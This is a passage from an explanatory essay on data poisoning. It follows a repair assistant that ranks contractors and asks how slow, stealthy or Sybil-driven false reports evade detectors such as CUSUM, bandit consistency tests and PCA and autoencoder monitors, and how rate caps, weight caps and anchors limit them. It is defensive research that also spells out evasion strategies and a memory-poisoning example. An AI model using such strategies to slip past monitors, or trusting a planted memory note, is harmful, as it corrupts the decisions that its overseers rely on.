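The fixed-baseline test looks at one week at a time and forgets the others. Ten weeks in a row that are each slightly low can be much stronger evidence than one very low week. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. For contractor A it could be

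new total = old total + (240 − this week's "fixed" reports) − 4

with the total set back to 0 whenever it would go below. The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 48.

The 240 is the number of "fixed" reports that the baseline predicts. The 4 is an allowance, equal to one percentage point, which stops ordinary bad luck from piling up. Setting the total back to 0 means that a contractor can't save up credit in good weeks and use it to hide bad ones, as B could do with its clean invoices in the tier system. If the attack ran exactly as planned, with no chance variation, the total would grow like this:

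| Week | "Fixed" reports | Shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 236 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 234 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 232 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 230 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 228 | 12 | 20 |
| 7 | 226 | 14 | 30 |
| 8 | 224 | 16 | 42 |
| 9 | 222 | 18 | 56 |

The alarm comes in week 9, when A's rate is still 55.5 percent. Chance could make the alarm come two or three weeks earlier or later.

A lower threshold brings the alarm forward but produces more false ones. A standard approximation gives these figures for honest reports:

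| Alarm threshold | Alarm under the attack | Average time between false alarms, one contractor | The same for 50 contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Week 8 | 2 years | 2 weeks |
| 48 | Week 9 | 8 years | 8 weeks |
| 64 | Week 10 | 30 years | 32 weeks |

Here two more weeks of delay make false alarms about 16 times rarer, which is worthwhile for a company that watches many contractors. But these figures hold only if the baseline is exactly right. If A's honest rate is 59 percent instead of 60, the threshold of 48 gives a false alarm about every 37 weeks.

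CUSUM has its biggest advantage when the attackers stop early. Suppose B's friends lower A's rate to 57 percent and hold it there. The single-week test with a threshold of three standard errors would take about half a year on average to raise an alarm, and CUSUM about seven weeks. If they stop at 59.5 percent, CUSUM takes about two years, because the fall is smaller than the allowance. The allowance is in effect the amount of poisoning the company has decided to tolerate, which is reasonable unless A leads B by less than a point.

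### Is slow poisoning always harder to detect?

People often say that the slower an attack is, the harder it is to detect. This is true of comparisons with recent weeks, but only partly true of CUSUM, as three ways of lowering A's rate show:

| Speed of the fall | Alarm | A's rate by then | False reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points at once | Week 2 | 50 percent | 80 |
| Half a point a week | Week 9 | 55.5 percent | 90 |
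| A tenth of a point a week | Week 25 | 57.5 percent | 130 |

The slowest attacker stays hidden for almost half a year but has moved A by only 2.5 points when the alarm goes off. The attack fails if A leads B by five points, but if A leads by two, it succeeds in week 20, five weeks before the alarm. So the company should consider the smallest change that would alter its decisions when it sets its threshold.

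A slow attack is also hard to sustain, because B needs friendly tenants month after month, and each of them may talk or leave a trace of the discount they got. A one-time attack, such as the single planted text that Yang and colleagues tested, avoids these risks. A false note in the repair assistant's memory that B is the preferred contractor creates no run of odd reports for CUSUM to add up, so the company might find the note only by reading the memory.

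### A consistency test for bandits

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, designed a test that needs no separate baseline. It checks whether an arm's rewards are homogeneous, meaning that they could all have come from one fixed distribution. Each time a reward arrives, the bandit takes the arm's running average and puts a margin on either side:

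margin after n rewards = σ × √((2/n) × log(π² × N × n² / (3δ)))

Here N is the number of arms, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole run. If nobody has altered the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ the arm's true average lies inside all of these intervals, so they share at least one point. If they don't, the bandit raises an alarm.

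In the paper's simulations, with ten arms, noise of 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the margin after one reward is 0.36. Suppose the best arm's first reward is 1.0 and the attacker's target has a true average of 0.5. The first interval's lower end is then 0.64. As rewards accumulate, the margins shrink towards zero, so the attacker can't hold the best arm's running average much below 0.64 without triggering an alarm. That is still above 0.5, so the bandit keeps choosing the best arm if the attacker avoids an alarm.

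The attack of Jun and colleagues has this problem because it forces every other arm's average below the target's. In simulations against UCB, Wang and colleagues found that their test detected the attack with high probability, usually early. They also proved that if the first reward is high enough and the test raises no alarm, the number of times UCB picks the target can grow only in proportion to the total change in rewards, or with the logarithm of the number of rounds. To get the target picked in nearly every round without raising an alarm, an attacker would therefore need a total change in rewards that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They proved a similar limit for epsilon-greedy.

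### When a stealthy attack still gets through

If the first reward in the example is 0.8 instead of 1.0, the first interval starts at 0.44, which is below the target's 0.5. The attacker can now lower the arm's average below the target's while every interval still overlaps. Wang and colleagues built such an attack and proved that it succeeds with high probability against both UCB and epsilon-greedy. The total change again grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Success depends on the first reward of the first arm the bandit tries, which is partly luck.

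A test of consistency over time can't detect the attack on the other arms. The attacker sees the first arm's reward, works out how low the others have to look, and lowers all of their rewards by a constant amount, starting with the first reward from each. The false rewards are consistent with one another because the shift is the same throughout. Comparing them with a trusted baseline could reveal it.

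The guarantee also disappears for yes/no reports. With two contractors, noise of 0.5 and δ at 0.05, the margin after one report is 1.56, which is wider than the whole scale, so A's first report can never be high enough for the protection to apply. The alarm can still go off later, but if A has 200 honest reports with a steady average of 0.60, it takes about 250 false complaints to trigger it. By the earlier calculation, 41 false complaints were enough to change the ranking, and 250 could keep A from another turn under UCB until about round 54,000.

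The test is also slow to detect a gradual fall. After 10,400 honest reports, with the attack lowering A's rate by half a point a week, it would raise an alarm in about week 37, when the weekly rate is down to 41.5 percent. CUSUM took nine weeks. The test is slower because its running average mixes each new week with all earlier data, and its margins must be wide enough to avoid false alarms at any point in the run. However, CUSUM needs a baseline before it can start, so the two tests have different uses.

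For some randomised algorithms, a stealthy attack can succeed whatever the first reward is. A UCB bandit's choices depend only on the rewards it has seen, and it does well if those rewards stay within the margins, which limits what a hidden attacker can achieve. A randomised algorithm may do well for most of its random draws but not all of them. Wang and colleagues constructed randomised algorithms that perform well on honest rewards but have special ways of choosing arms that an attacker can exploit without being detected. Their proof doesn't show that Thompson sampling or any other commonly used randomised algorithm has this weakness, and epsilon-greedy, which is also randomised, has its own proven limit on what a hidden attacker can achieve.

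Wang and colleagues mention restarting the estimates as one option after an alarm, but don't discuss it further. If the restart is careless, B could wipe out A's long good record with a burst of obviously false complaints. The test also assumes that A's true success rate never changes, so it could raise an alarm when A's best plumber retires.

### Detectors that retrain on what they let pass

Security researchers studied gradual poisoning years earlier in systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues examined networks in which computers report measurements used to place each one on a kind of map. Defences tried to reject reports that differed too much from expected values. A gradual attack defeats these defences by keeping each false report close enough to the expected values to be accepted. The name comes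 from the folk tale that a frog won't notice if the water heats up slowly.

The best-known case involves a detector for attacks on internet backbone networks. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of measurements. The detector removes four such patterns from each new traffic measurement and raises an alarm if what remains is large. Before flooding a route with traffic, an attacker can send smaller irregular bursts along it so the detector learns to treat big swings on that route as normal.

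Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured how well this works. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 percent of attacks. After one week of extra bursts that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10 percent, it missed 24 percent. Raising traffic by 5 percent a week for three weeks let half the attacks through.

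The longer study that followed, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), tested several rates of poisoning. Each week, the operator threw out the measurements the detector had flagged, then retrained it. When the added traffic grew by 1 to 5 percent a week, the detector flagged only about 5 percent of it. At 15 percent a week, it flagged much more at first, but after about a month the share had dropped to the same level because enough of the poison had entered the training data. Filtering out suspicious data before retraining is therefore a weak defence if the filter learned from the data it let through last time.

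Poisoning slowly saved the attacker little traffic. Poisoning in a single week required about 18 percent more traffic for half the attacks to get through, while three weekly increases of 5 percent compound to about 16 percent. Most of the benefit of going slowly comes from avoiding a large jump in any one week.

These multi-week results come from synthetic traffic that Rubinstein and colleagues modelled on one real week. Their six months of real data changed too much for the detector to work reliably from one week to the next, even without an attack. Steady traffic should have been easy for the detector, so its failure there is convincing, but the exact percentages may not hold on a real network. Rubinstein and colleagues also point out that the detector can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. The letting company has the same difficulty with A.

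Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the usual measure of spread with one based on medians. A few extreme values can greatly increase the usual measure but hardly affect a median. The researchers report that poisoning had little effect on the resulting model and that accuracy on clean data barely changed. This kind of protection works only if the poisoned measurements are a minority.

### A detector that resisted

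*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports a more encouraging result for industrial equipment. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings, then tries to reconstruct them. It raised an alert when it reconstructed a reading badly. The operator regularly retrained the detector on data that had raised no alert. The attacker controlled a sensor, knew everything about the model, and looked for a series of false readings that would gradually train the detector to accept a dangerous one, such as a low water level reported for a full tank.

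Researchers tried using poisoning to get ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant in Singapore past the detector. None succeeded at full size. After the researchers scaled the attacks down, four got through, at between about a third and 70 percent of their original size. One of the four needed no poisoning, because the scaled-down attack was already below the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

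The extra sensors helped because the laws of physics connect the readings. If a tank's reported level falls while water keeps flowing in and nothing flows out, at least one reading is false. The attacker has to teach the detector to accept that contradiction without causing alerts on honest data. Kravchik and Shabtai also suggest that the model's small size made it hard to change one behaviour without disturbing others. The result is good evidence of resistance but doesn't prove it, because their search methods might have missed a sequence that works.

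Physical laws don't constrain tenants' reports, but some other records should change with them. If A were really getting worse, more of its customers would book a second visit for the same fault, and A would probably buy more replacement parts. If A's rate fell without a change in either, that would be a reason to send an inspector. B's friends could book unnecessary second visits to make the decline look real, but each visit would take up a tenant's afternoon and bring a plumber who may notice that nothing is broken.

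### Detection thresholds under gradual drift

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how fast a gradual change must be to become noticeable. Four simulated robots learned to walk, and a separate model learned to predict each robot's next sensor readings. In trials of up to 1,000 steps, Hong let the first 300 run normally, then added a steadily growing error to the readings and checked whether the model's prediction errors set off an alarm.

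Detection had a sharp speed threshold in every robot and with every type of detector. Drift slower than the threshold almost never set off an alarm, and slightly faster drift nearly always did. The threshold depended on the robot and on the detector's settings, which could change it about tenfold. Larger prediction models made better predictions but didn't help detect slower drift. The detectors compared recent errors with errors from the normal steps at the start. Hong mentions CUSUM as earlier work but didn't test it, so the threshold may not apply to a method that adds up small differences.

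None of the detectors caught an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative halves cancelling out, but that can't be the whole reason, because one detector checked each prediction error separately, without averaging. The comparison with steady drift was also uneven, because at the same setting the steady error could grow to 700 times the cyclical error's peak.

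The drift in this study isn't poisoning, because a fixed formula corrupted the sensor readings, no attacker adapted to the alarm, and the model didn't learn from the corrupted readings. The study is therefore evidence about how hard gradual change is to notice, not about what an attacker could teach a system.

One of its findings does carry over in part. The one-legged robot often fell over before any detector responded. At one drift speed it fell 25 steps after the drift began, on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. (It fell in roughly half the trials even with almost no drift, so part of this was ordinary clumsiness.)

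The repair assistant could also start moving jobs from A to B before the alarm is raised. Suppose B's rate is 57 percent and the assistant follows each week's reports closely. A's rate drops to 56.5 percent in week 7, two weeks before CUSUM raises its alarm, so the assistant starts to favour B. If it gives the contractor who looks worse only 5 of every 100 jobs, A's reports fall from 400 a week to about 21. With 21 reports, one week's standard error is nearly 11 points, more than the entire fall the company is trying to detect. The same lack of honest reports also helps the spaced fake records described earlier.

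## Limiting how fast and how far untrusted outcomes move an estimate

An alarm does little good if it goes off after the assistant has moved A's jobs to B. The company can gain time with a rate cap, which limits how much untrusted outcomes may change an estimate in a given period. To limit the final error as well, it needs an influence cap, which limits the total weight untrusted outcomes may ever carry or the total change they may ever cause. Lowering the learning rate gains time but doesn't limit the final error, though engineers often expect it to do both.

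### What a lower learning rate does

Suppose A's estimate is 0.60 and B's is 0.50, and B's friends repeatedly file false "not fixed" complaints about A. With a learning rate of 0.1, each complaint multiplies A's estimate by 0.9, so the first lowers it to 0.54 and the second to 0.486, which is below B's. With a rate of 0.01, each complaint multiplies the estimate by 0.99, and A doesn't fall below B until the 19th.

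The lower rate also keeps the estimate steadier when everyone is honest. If 60 percent of A's tenants report "fixed", the estimate typically differs from 0.60 by about 11 points at a rate of 0.1, which is more than A's whole lead, and by about 3.5 points at a rate of 0.01.

The outcome is different when the false complaints keep coming, mixed in with honest reports. If one sixth of A's reports are false complaints and 60 percent of the rest say "fixed", the average report is 5/6 × 0.60 = 0.50. On average, the estimate keeps falling until it reaches that level:

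expected estimate after n reports = 0.50 + 0.10 × (1 − learning rate)^n

| Learning rate | False complaints in a row that put A below 0.50 | Mixed reports until A has lost half its lead | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 69 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 183 | 693 | 0.50 |

Changing the rate over time doesn't solve this. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that train on one batch of data after another. In the simplest case of their proof, the model estimates a single number and the attacker shifts every report by the same amount, Δ. Each update keeps a fraction c of the old error and replaces the rest with the error in the new report. After T updates, the expected error is

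Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (starting error − Δ)

If the product of the fractions shrinks to zero, the error ends at Δ. If it doesn't, the model always keeps some of its starting error, even when nobody attacks, so no schedule of learning rates avoids both problems. For A, false complaints in one sixth of the reports have the same average effect as a Δ of −0.10.

Hu and Duan did find two kinds of attack that a model can withstand. The first hits only a limited number of batches, however long training goes on. Their defence against it compares each update with the previous one and discards those that deviate too much. The second adds limited noise that averages out to zero. B's friends fit neither description if they complain every week, because their reports all push the estimate in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that the model can learn only from the stream of possibly poisoned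 data, whereas a company that can send an inspector has another source of information.

### How large an untrusted share an estimate can tolerate

To bound the final error, the company has to know how much weight untrusted reports can carry before they reverse the order of two contractors. Let A's true success rate be a, B's be b, and the gap between them d. Untrusted reports carry a share s of the weight in both estimates. In the worst case, every untrusted report on A is 0 and every one on B is 1, so on average

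A's estimate = (1 − s) × a

B's estimate = (1 − s) × b + s

A stays ahead as long as (1 − s) × d is greater than s, which means

s < d / (1 + d)

| True gap between the contractors | Largest untrusted share that keeps the order |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% |
| 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 0.30 | 23.1% |

A small amount of poisoning can change the result of a close contest. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) found that the effect of poisoning depends on how difficult the learning task is, and that typical defences work only under some conditions.

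The formula is cautious because it assumes that every untrusted report is hostile and that the attacker can lie about both contractors. If B's friends can only complain about A, the limit rises to d/a, which is one sixth when A is at 0.60. If they can only praise B, it is d/(1 − b), or one fifth. But the formula describes averages, so an estimate just inside the limit can still fall on the wrong side by chance.

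The attackers' share of reports also has to be measured separately for each contractor's estimate. If 50 contractors have 100 honest reports each, a hundred false complaints make up only 2 percent of all reports, but half of A's if they all concern A. The share can also change without the attackers doing anything new. If B's friends file nine complaints about A per 100 jobs while A gets 95 of those jobs, they supply 8.7 percent of A's reports. Once A has fallen behind and gets only five of the jobs, the same nine complaints make up 64 percent.

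A trust tier compares a contractor's average with a threshold, such as 0.95, instead of with a rival's average. A contractor who bills 90 percent of its jobs correctly reaches 0.95 only if half its record is false praise. An honest contractor who bills 97 percent correctly drops below 0.95 when false disputes make up just over 2 percent of its record. A tier that only very good contractors can reach therefore resists false praise much better than false disputes.

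### An early bound on the attacker's share

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived a limit of the same form for a system that detects attacks on web servers. The detector represents each request as a point and raises an alarm when a new request lies more than a set radius from the centre, or centroid, of the normal ones. It keeps learning, so each accepted request moves the centre slightly.

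The attacker wants the detector to accept a request that lies outside the radius. She can't alter other people's traffic, but she can send her own. Her best strategy is to place each request exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the request she wants accepted. The detector accepts it, the centre moves a little, and the next request can lie a little further out.

If every request comes from the attacker, how far she can move the centre depends on how the detector weights old and new requests. Starting from n normal requests, i attack requests move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii when the detector keeps a running average of all past requests, a result that goes back to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. With a fixed learning rate, where each new request has a constant weight of 1/n, the limit is i/n radii. With n at 1,000, moving the centre three radii takes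 about 19,000 requests in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Kloft and Laskov concluded that the fixed-rate version, which gradually discounts old requests, is not secure by itself.

Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic changes the result completely. If she supplies a share ν of the requests, the centre moves on average by no more than

ν / (1 − ν) radii

however long she continues. Her requests each push the centre outwards with a force of one radius, while honest requests pull it back in proportion to the distance it has already moved. The centre stops where the two balance. Turned round, the formula gives the share she needs for a displacement of D radii, D/(1 + D). The repair example leads to the same expression because it has the same balance, with the whole rating scale in place of the radius and the gap between the contractors in place of the displacement.

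Kloft and Laskov used recorded web traffic to calculate this critical share for 20 types of attack, and got values between 5.5 and 15.2 percent. They then simulated one attack whose critical share was 15.2 percent. It failed when the attacker supplied 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 percent.

The simple bound assumes that the detector accepts every honest request. In practice, once the centre has moved, the detector rejects some honest requests, which raises the attacker's share of the accepted ones. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered limits on traffic alone insufficient. In their design, the detector also monitors the rate at which it rejects honest requests. If that rate gets too high, it loads an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while.

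### Five kinds of limit

Suppose A has 100 verified outcomes (confirmed by a check that B can't influence), and 60 of them are "fixed", so A's estimate starts at 0.60. In the worst case, every tenant's report on A after that is a false complaint, and 100 arrive each day for 30 days.

| Limit | A's estimate after 100 complaints | After 3,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Only a learning rate of 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
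| The same, with outcomes clipped to the range 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| A learning rate of 0.001 for tenants | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| A change of at most 0.005 a day | 0.595 | 0.45 |
| A total weight of at most 10 for tenants | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| A distance of at most 0.04 from an anchor at 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Clipping replaces any outcome outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it:

clipped outcome = the outcome, but no lower than the floor and no higher than the ceiling

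Clipping reports to a fixed range limits the effect of one extreme report, but it achieves nothing for yes/no reports. With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, false reports have a fifth less effect, but the gap between A and B also shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so the tolerable share remains 9.1 percent. Clipping the size of each step is worse. If no report may count as more than 0.2 away from the current estimate, a "fixed" and a "not fixed" move the estimate by the same amount in the middle of the scale, and a contractor who honestly fixes 60 percent of its jobs ends up with an estimate of about 0.87.

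Clipping is more useful for outcomes that can be very large, such as the amount in dispute on an invoice. One false dispute over £3,000 among 100 invoices raises the average disputed amount by £30, but by only £2 if the company counts any dispute above £200 as £200. A genuine £3,000 fraud then also counts as £200. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this trade-off for data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A higher ceiling preserves more of the information in honest examples but lets each poisoned example move the estimate further, so the best ceiling depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. In one version of the paper's model, where doubling the size of an outcome makes it eight times rarer, the company could double the ceiling if the poisoned share fell to an eighth of its previous level.

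Developers of larger models use clipping, which limits how much each training example can change the model. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested clipping against an attack that poisons the data once. It cut the attack's success rate from 47 to 9 percent for a simple model of shopping data, and from 50 to 21 percent for an image classifier. These results concern an attacker who needs a few examples to have a big effect, whereas Contractor B can use many examples that each have a small effect.

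A smaller learning rate for untrusted sources gives tenants' reports less weight than inspectors' reports. If a share f of all reports comes from tenants, the untrusted share of the long-run estimate is

s = f × tenants' rate / (f × tenants' rate + (1 − f) × inspectors' rate)

This bounds the error only while the mix of reports stays the same. Suppose tenants supply 95 percent of reports, and the rate is 0.01 for tenants and 0.1 for inspectors. Tenants' reports still carry 66 percent of the weight. To reduce that to 9.1 percent, the company would have to lower the tenants' rate to about 0.0005. B's friends could undo a tenfold reduction in the rate by filing ten times as many reports. In the example above, no inspections arrive during the attack, and the estimate drops almost to zero.

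With a daily budget, the assistant adds up the changes that tenants' reports would make in a day and cuts the total if it exceeds the limit:

change applied = the day's net change, but no more than the budget in either direction

Over t days, untrusted reports can move the estimate by at most t times the daily budget. At half a point a day, A takes at least 20 days to fall behind B if B's estimate stays the same, and at least ten if B's rises at the same speed. After that, nothing prevents A from falling behind. The budget has to limit the day's net change because, at a learning rate of 0.01, one complaint lowers an estimate of 0.60 by 0.6 points. If the assistant stopped updating once it had used up its half point, only the day's first report would count.

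A cap on total untrusted weight does bound the final error. The company averages all tenants' reports and gives the average a fixed weight w next to the verified outcomes:

estimate = (verified "fixed" + w × tenants' average) / (verified outcomes + w)

A and B keep their order on average if the tenants' combined weight, w, is less than the gap, d, times the number of verified outcomes for each contractor. With 100 verified outcomes and a gap of 0.10, the tenants' combined weight can be almost 10, whether 50 of them report or 50,000. The guarantee doesn't hold for contractors who are closer together than the chosen gap. Under this limit, a new contractor's tenants also have no influence until someone has verified some of the contractor's work.

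An anchor is a trusted reference value from which untrusted outcomes may move an estimate only a set distance D:

estimate = the tenants' estimate, but no more than D above or below the anchor

If A's anchor is 0.60, B's is 0.50 and D is 0.04, A's estimate can't fall below 0.56 and B's can't rise above 0.54. The order can't change if the anchors are more than 2D apart. Within its band, an estimate can follow tenants' reports with no limit on speed, so it reflects small real changes sooner than it would with a low cap on weight. But attackers can also move the estimate anywhere within the band, and if two anchors are less than 2D apart, attackers can decide the order.

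Only verified outcomes may move the anchor. If the company reset it each month to the current estimate, the anchor would become another rate cap, limiting only how fast the estimate could move. B's friends could then lower A's estimate by four points a month, and it would fall below 0.50 in the third month.

### When an anchor goes out of date

An anchor does harm if it no longer reflects the truth. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studied image classifiers that keep adjusting to changing conditions while a penalty pulls them back towards a frozen original. On the hardest images, the original was right only about 1 percent of the time, yet existing methods kept pulling towards it at full strength. The paper calls this blind anchoring and proposes weakening the pull when the original's predictions become uncertain. This reduced errors in most tests,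 though usually by about a percentage point or less. The method lost its advantage when the original was confidently wrong.

None of these tests involved an attacker, who could exploit an anchor that loosens automatically. If the company loosened A's anchor whenever tenants' reports disagreed with it, B's friends could loosen it by complaining. It would be better to respond to persistent disagreement by sending an inspector, whose findings can move the anchor.

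### What the limits cost

All these limits slow the response to real changes. Suppose A's true rate falls from 80 to 65 percent while B's stays at 75. If the company allows A's estimate to move half a point a week, it takes ten weeks to reach B's level. Over those ten weeks, A gets 360 jobs a week that should have gone to B, and about 360 more repairs fail in total as a result. With an anchor at 80 percent and a maximum distance of 4 points, A's estimate would stop at 76 percent, and B would not get the jobs until verified outcomes moved the anchor.

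Contractors with little work suffer most from low learning rates. At a rate of 0.1, an estimate closes 90 percent of the distance to a new true rate after about 22 reports. At 0.01, it takes about 230 reports, or most of a year for a contractor with five jobs a week.

Attackers can also use up a shared budget. Suppose the company receives 400 honest reports about A each week but counts only the first 40 reports it gets. If B's friends file 40 complaints early on Monday, no honest report about A counts until the following week. The limit still restricts how far A can fall, but the company learns nothing true about A from its tenants that week.

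B can protect itself the same way. Its friends fill B's own quota with "fixed" every Monday, so complaints about its bad work arrive too late to count. A contractor that earned a good estimate honestly could then stop doing the work properly, and the cap would keep complaints from lowering its estimate.

The company could instead wait until the end of the week and pick 40 reports at random. B's friends would then gain nothing by reporting early, but they could still gain by sending more reports. If they add 40 false reports to 400 honest ones, they get fewer than four of the 40 places on average, but if they add 3,600, they get an average of 36. For a simple success rate, giving the average of all reports a fixed total weight has the same expected result without the random variation. Random selection makes more sense when each selected report takes time or money to process, as when an inspector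 visits the flat.

Separate budgets limit the effect of volume. If the tenants live in 20 buildings, the company could reserve two of the 40 places for each building. Friends in three buildings could then take at most six places, however much they send. This works because B can't invent a building as easily as an account.

If complaints and praise had separate budgets of 20 reports each, neither could crowd out the other, but both would fill up every week for any busy contractor. The reports that counted would then always be half "fixed" and half "not fixed", whatever the contractor's real success rate.

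### Why a percentage may not protect a language model

The share formula doesn't apply to language models, where the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues found this even though their larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data as the smaller ones.

A percentage cap therefore allows more false votes as a service grows. One percent is 100 votes among 10,000 but 10,000 among a million, and in the multiple-choice tests of Hillel and colleagues, 100 votes were already enough. The operator also needs to limit the number of untrusted examples, preferably for each subject separately, since an attacker is likely to concentrate on a single subject.

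With some training methods, an attacker must control more preferences as the number of users grows, but not proportionally more. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves an upper limit on the probability that manipulated user preferences change the final model at all, for a method that adjusts a language model in repeated rounds. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many preferences, which is a tenth of the previous percentage. A percentage cap that was safe for the smaller service could therefore be too high for the larger one.

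Percentages remain useful against an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The decline followed a power law, growing in proportion to the corrupted share raised to a fixed power.

That power determines how much a stricter cap helps. In smooth mathematical models it is 2, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage a hundredfold. In Halder and colleagues' model of data with rare, extreme examples, with the same eightfold rarity as before, a tenfold cut reduces the damage by a factor of about 22 when data are plentiful, but only about 4 when the number of parameters grows along with the data. These two figures come from a form of linear regression, and Halder and colleagues offer the connection to real language models as a hypothesis.

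### Choosing the numbers

1. Decide the smallest gap that matters. If the assistant wrongly prefers B when the true gap is 0.02, the company loses two repairs per 100 jobs, which it may accept. If a gap of 0.10 would be too expensive, d is 0.10.

2. Count the verified outcomes for each contractor and set the total weight of untrusted reports well below d times that number. For 100 verified outcomes, the limit is 10, and a weight of 5 leaves a margin. Even if every tenant lied, A would average 0.571 and B 0.524. The verified outcomes also vary by chance, with a standard error of about 5 points for 100 inspections, so a contractor who matters a great deal needs more of them.

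3. If the company prefers anchors, choose a distance below half the gap, such as 0.04, and reduce it further if the anchors rest on few inspections.

4. Set the rate cap from the time it takes to detect and investigate an attack. The CUSUM test raised its alarm in week 9 when A's reports worsened by half a point a week. If an investigation takes two more weeks, the estimates must not cross within 11 weeks. With A falling and B rising, a gap of 10 points allows each of them about 0.45 points a week. A slower attack takes longer to detect, but it also moves the estimates less.

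5. Weigh the protection against its cost. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, do this by choosing settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss under attack

The attacker in their model sees the current estimate before choosing each false report, and each new report has a fixed chance of being hers. They calculate an upper limit on the damage she can do, and in tests with up to 5 percent poisoned data, no attack they tried did more damage than that. The number κ is how much the operator cares about an attack compared with everyday accuracy, and no formula gives its value. The method works for estimating an average and for simple linear models, which is enough for the repair assistant but not for a large language model. To estimate the ordinary loss, the company can replay its old records, including periods when a contractor actually got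 better or worse, and count the failed repairs each setting would have caused.

6. For a model that learns from votes or examples, set a maximum number per subject in addition to a percentage. The number has to come from experiments on that model, because the figures for other models and training methods differ too much to borrow.

7. Recalculate the shares whenever the flow of reports changes. A limit that was safe while A had 95 of every 100 jobs may be far too loose when it has five.

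## Deciding how much weight each source gets

The caps described so far limit what all untrusted reports can do together. A company can also limit each source separately, for instance to one report per account, but one attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. Security researchers call this use of fake identities a Sybil attack.

B will keep opening accounts as long as they bring in more than they cost. Suppose a higher place in the assistant's ranking is worth £3,000 to B, and B needs 41 false complaints about A to get it, as in the earlier bandit example. The attack is then profitable if each account costs less than about £73, and an account that requires only an email address costs almost nothing.

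### Making identities expensive

In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues describe a weakness in each of the usual ways of making fake accounts harder to get. Passport or credit card checks raise privacy concerns and scare away honest users. Codes sent by text message don't stop an attacker who has cheap phone accounts. Attackers can copy a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle meant to keep out software, onto their own website for visitors to solve. A fee for each account also puts off honest users. Computational puzzles don't stop an attacker with a network of hijacked computers, who can solve them in bulk.

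The letting company has an advantage because it can tie each account to a lease, and B can't rent 41 flats for £3,000. But if real tenants will file a false report for a £10 discount, 41 reports cost only £410. Yu and colleagues treat bribed and stolen accounts like invented ones, and the company should too. The relevant price is that of the cheapest additional false report, however B gets it.

### Caps on groups and channels

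The company could instead cap groups that B can't easily multiply. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues) describes SumUp, a system that does this with a network of users who have declared that they trust one another. An attacker can create a million fake accounts and link them to each other, but needs real people to link any of them to the rest of the network. With high probability, SumUp counts no more bogus votes than there are links between honest users and the attacker's accounts.

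Even that may be too many. Yu and colleagues point out that perhaps 1 percent of a site's honest users vote on any one item. On a site with a million honest users, that is 10,000 votes. If each user has ten links, an attacker who takes over 1,000 accounts gets about 10,000 links, enough to match the honest vote at one vote per link.

Reserving an equal share for each building, as in the previous section, can backfire if the buildings differ in size. Suppose 400 tenants live in the 20 buildings, each of which gets 5 percent of the weight. B needs only six friends to control three two-flat buildings, which gives them 15 percent of the weight instead of the 1.5 percent they would have without the group rule. For two contractors 10 points apart, the earlier calculation put the largest safe share at 9.1 percent, so the group rule makes this attack possible. A better rule weights each building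 by its number of reports up to a maximum, which limits the weight of large buildings without giving small ones as much weight as large ones.

Caps on the weight of each channel, such as the feedback form or the photographs, also help only if an attacker who reaches one channel can't reach the others. B can influence both of these channels, since it takes the photographs itself and can offer discounts to the tenants who fill in the form.

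### Making raters earn their influence

In the design that Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed, a new rater starts with almost no influence and gets more by improving the system's predictions. They designed it for recommender systems, such as a site that predicts which films a user will like. It works as follows, as Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a letter from 2008:

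1. The system notes its prediction for an item before and after a rater's rating arrives.
2. It waits until the user who receives the recommendations has rated the item too.
3. It calculates how much the rater's change reduced or increased the error of the prediction.
4. It adds the result to the rater's running total.
5. On the next item, it limits the rater's influence so that the worst possible harm is no greater than the running total plus a small starting allowance.

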